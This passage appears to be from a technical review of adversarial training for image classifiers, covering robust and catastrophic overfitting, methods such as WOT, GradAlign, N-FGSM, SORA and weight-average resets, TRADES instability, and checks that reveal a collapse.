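SWA can do worse than early stopping. On SVHN, its robust accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 45.7% for early stopping. The 2023 study therefore proposes weighted optimization trajectories (WOT), which learns how much of each recent change in the weights to keep. WOT sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and, from epoch 100, repeats the following steps.

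1. Training runs as usual for 1,600 updates. WOT saves the change in the weights over each block of 400 updates, which gives four changes Δw₁ to Δw₄.
2. It attacks the held-out images and searches for four factors between 0 and 1 that minimise the robust loss on them.
3. It multiplies each change by its factor, adds the results to the weights from before step 1, and continues training from there.

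A second version, WOT-B, learns separate factors for each group of layers. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for the best and final checkpoints. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, so the final one can score higher under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.0 / 42.5 | 51.8 / 46.8 |
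| SWA | 48.9 / 48.6 | 53.4 / 52.3 |
| WOT | 48.0 / 48.4 | 52.8 / 52.9 |
| WOT-B | 48.9 / 49.0 | 52.2 / 53.9 |

WOT-B eliminates the decline on both networks, but its final accuracy on the ResNet-18 is only 0.4 points above SWA's. Its advantage is much larger on SVHN, where it reaches 51.8%. The learned factors fall close to zero as training continues, so the method prevents overfitting largely by barely changing the weights from then on, much as early stopping would.

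The held-out images are essential. Choosing the factors on training images instead gave a robust accuracy of only 41.0%, because movements that overfit the training images also lower the loss on them. Training the weights on the held-out images gave 45.3%. Four factors per round, or a few more in WOT-B, leave much less room to overfit 1,000 images than millions of weights do.

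## Sudden collapse under single-step training

Weight averaging and augmentation counter a decline in robustness that takes many epochs. A model can also lose nearly all its robustness within a single epoch of adversarial training, mostly when the attack takes only one gradient step. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Researchers accept the risk because single-step training is fast. With FGSM, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 6.3 minutes, compared with 17.5 minutes for seven-step PGD. Both runs used a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD code, with a different network, took 83 hours on the same hardware, so most of the speedup over that code comes from differences other than the single step.

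Catastrophic overfitting shares little with robust overfitting except the name.

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Many epochs | Often less than one epoch |
| Multi-step robustness on training images | Keeps rising | Falls to almost zero |
| Test accuracy under the training attack | Falls | Jumps |
| Immediate cause | Close fit to the training images | The attack stops finding the worst inputs |

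*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) eliminated the sudden collapse with a method described below, but test robustness still declined slightly with longer training.

### How one gradient step misses the worst input

FGSM relies on the loss being linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear by taking the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. They call this gradient alignment, and it equals 1 for a linear loss.

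In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Until then, its loss under PGD was never more than 5% above its loss under FGSM. At the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

A one-dimensional example shows how both can happen at once. Let t be the distance from the image along the attack direction, in units of 1/255, and let the attack budget be 8. The loss is 0.2 + 0.1t before the collapse and 0.2 + 0.8t − 0.1t² afterwards. With two classes, the network is wrong wherever the loss exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

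| Distance t | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

FGSM always jumps to t = 8. On the straight line, the loss is highest there and the network's prediction is wrong. On the bent curve, the loss there is 0.2 and the prediction is correct, although the network is wrong at every distance from about 0.7 to 7.3. An attack with steps of 2 reaches the peak at t = 4. FGSM training lowers the loss only at t = 8, so the hump between 0 and 8 can grow.

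Real networks develop such humps. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of various sizes. The network's accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a collapsed network tended to lie inside the budget, while those of a robust network tended to lie near the budget's edge.

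The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Zeroing this filter raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

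They also attribute FGSM's early success to high gradient alignment at initialization. They prove that alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide single-layer network with random weights, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18.

### Random starts

Wong and colleagues start the FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget and clip the result back into it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. They measured robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255.

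| Training attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

*Fast is better than free* describes FGSM training with a random start as equally effective as PGD training. FGSM training did match the PGD results published at the time, but PGD training with the same speed-ups had 4.6 points higher robust accuracy.

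They attribute the benefit of random starts to variety, since plain FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, while random starts also produce smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD training to use only perturbations that move every value by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so this kind of variety is not necessary.

They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. For a step of size α, clipping leaves a root-mean-square change per pixel value of

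$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}} .$$

With a random start, ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the root-mean-square perturbation per coordinate is about 7.1/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start, both with early stopping. Neither the random start nor the smaller step removes the underlying problem, and training with a random start still collapsed at ε = 10/255.

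### GradAlign and N-FGSM

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, penalises the loss for bending. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),$$

where η is random noise within the budget. Only the directions of the gradients matter, not their lengths. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. Differentiating a function of gradients requires a second backward pass through the first, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone.

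de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, get a similar effect from noise. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes an FGSM step of size ε from there and does not clip the result back into the budget. At a budget of 8/255, a training image can therefore differ from the original by as much as 24/255. Over a wide range of budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness at a third of the cost.

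This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on perturbation length. N-FGSM training stays stable even though its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's, assuming the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs. Plots of the loss around images show no distortion after N-FGSM training, so strong noise may keep the loss close to linear without an explicit penalty. Clipping undoes part of this benefit because it removes much of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation closer to pure noise.

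### The path of the weights during the collapse

These explanations concern the loss as a function of the input. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) instead tracks how the weights change during training. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

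Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged weights stayed at 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. With finer checkpoints, the steep part of the fall lasted only about 75 batches. The images with the smallest logit margins tended to lose their robustness first, and images lost it in a similar order in a second run.

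Pan then moved in straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, computing new FGSM perturbations at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along each line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, 69–77% of the robustness disappeared, mostly in the last part of the line. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. Pan concludes that training does not push the weights back because the training loss barely changes.

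But the line is flat only when the loss is measured with FGSM. On the bent curve above, the loss at t = 8 can stay the same while the peak rises, and PGD would detect the higher peak. Pan's measurement therefore complements the local-linearity account by showing its consequence in weight space.

A simpler explanation for the stability of the average than Pan's is that it moves slowly. It keeps 99.95% of its value at each update, so 75 batches after a sudden jump in the weights, it has moved less than 4% of the distance. Pan's explanation, that the drift is random noise and averaging cancels it, is weaker. If each update adds an independent random shift, a plain average over the path also drifts, with about a third of the weights' mean squared displacement. In earlier benchmark runs on CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights in 4 of 11 cases and had not collapsed by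 the end of training in the other seven.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to check PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, training continues from the averaged weights. The threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points. These resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have at most five.

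The underlying method is a single-step attack with two penalties that keep the logits of clean and perturbed images close together. Without resets to the averaged weights, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending at about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With resets, all four reached 50.2–50.6%, though only one needed a reset. In that run, a detection threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. A reset at a fixed epoch, chosen knowing when the collapse would occur, gave 50.0%, so the recovery comes from the averaged weights rather than from how the collapse is detected.

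The next table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, under AutoAttack at 8/255. All the results except those for Pan's method come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |
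| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Pan's method matches PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 in about half the training time. No reset occurred in the main runs on the other two datasets, so the gains there come from the penalties. Pan also notes that seeing no collapse in four runs is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Resets do not rescue plain FGSM training, where they gave 38.3%, about what the benchmark obtains from the average alone. Pan attributes this failure to a steady bias in the drift, which shifts the average too, so each reset returns to a worse point. Without limits on the number and spacing of resets, one run triggered 68 in 100 epochs. A reset also leaves the training attack unchanged, so the same collapse can happen again. In Pan's method, the penalties keep the average in a robust region long enough for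 a reset to help.

### The comparison with backdoors

High accuracy under FGSM could also mean that the network identifies the class from the perturbation, which can carry information about the class because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a trigger pattern to training images so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the image's content. On this account, a collapsed network has one pathway for ordinary image features and another for trigger-like features of the perturbation.

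This would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy, since the attack adds a clue to the class. When Zhao and colleagues penalised perturbations that resemble the average for their class, the collapse disappeared, which is evidence for triggers. But the perturbations of different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped afterwards, the opposite of what strong class triggers would produce. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of each perturbation.

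One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a repair borrowed from backdoor research, could bring a collapsed network back to stable training, but the collapse tended to return. A more lasting remedy penalises weights that are unusually large for their layer, which Zhao and colleagues had found in collapsed networks. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM with a random start ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the penalty raised this to 15.7%, with no collapse in three runs. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not keep training stable.

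The oversized filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network is consistent with this explanation, but unusual weights are probably not the whole cause. When Pan restored the one-fifth of weight tensors that accounted for most of the change during a collapse, robust accuracy rose from 4% to only 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse.

GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at a perturbation size of 16/255, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable at that size. The penalty in Zhao's runs may have been too weak, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion made it ten times as strong at 16/255 as at 8/255.

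### SORA: choosing the step from the curvature

On the bent curve, FGSM would find the peak if it took a step of 4 instead of 8. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the right step size from two gradients. Let g be the input gradient at the start of the attack and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along the sign of g. If the loss is quadratic along this direction and curves downwards, it peaks at

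$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}} .$$

In the example, the slope is 0.8 at the start and −0.8 after a step of 8, so the formula gives 8/(1 + 1) = 4. If the slope does not fall, there is no peak ahead, so SORA uses its largest allowed step, which is 16/255 for a budget of 8/255.

Training already computes g for the attack, and the backward pass for the weights provides g′ with almost no extra computation. SORA avoids another attack step by applying the estimate from earlier batches to the next batch. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant and moves each pixel value by a random step between zero and α*.

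The benefit depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, so it adapted little. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the step size changed constantly, and SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on every dataset. For the rival methods they tuned, they found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

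They attribute the collapse partly to perturbations that vary too little in size, but their own tests on PathMNIST suggest that the choice of step size matters more. Removing that choice lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random variation between pixel values lowered it by only 0.2 points.

### Instability in TRADES

More attack steps make a collapse less likely but do not rule out a related failure. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 using TRADES with its usual ten-step attack. Two runs that differed only in random seed gave these accuracies, in per cent.

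| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable network scores better under PGD-10, but its true robustness is at most half as high. Square Attack uses no gradients and should normally be weaker than PGD-10, so its success indicates gradient masking. PGD-10 accuracy does not fall and some real robustness remains, unlike in catastrophic overfitting.

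The frequency of instability depends on β, the weight of the TRADES penalty. With batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none at higher values of β.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the attack's objective. The TRADES attack maximises the difference between the predictions on clean and perturbed images, and training minimises that difference as a penalty in the loss. The network can reduce the penalty either by becoming robust or by making its gradients useless to the attack. When the instability began, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights spiked, while the gradient of the loss on clean images stayed steady. In some epochs, training accuracy was higher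 on perturbed images than on clean ones, as can happen after a collapse under FGSM.

Some runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding noise to the images in ten batches whenever they measure the attack as too far from a local maximum. For the seeds that had been unstable, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation did not help.

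### Checks that reveal a collapse

The collapse does not show reliably in the training loss, and accuracy under a weak attack can even rise as it happens. In Pan's network, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was losing its robustness to PGD-10. The following checks are more informative.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy on perturbed and clean images | Perturbed images become easier than clean ones | Appears only once the failure has begun |
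| Cosine similarity of the input gradients before and after the attack step | Sudden fall towards zero | Detects bending only along that step |
| Five-step PGD on one training batch per epoch | Accuracy drops to almost zero | Gradient masking can hide the failure |
| Square Attack alongside PGD | Square Attack succeeds more often | Needs many forward passes |

The gradient check takes almost no extra compute and can signal a collapse early enough to act on. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM runs, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Wong and colleagues use the PGD check for early stopping. It usually detects a collapse too late to prevent it, but it shows which checkpoint to return to.

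None of these replaces running AutoAttack on images not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint. One of Pan's collapsed runs still had 59% accuracy under 10-step PGD on the validation images, and its gradients looked healthy, but its accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images had fallen to 25.6%.
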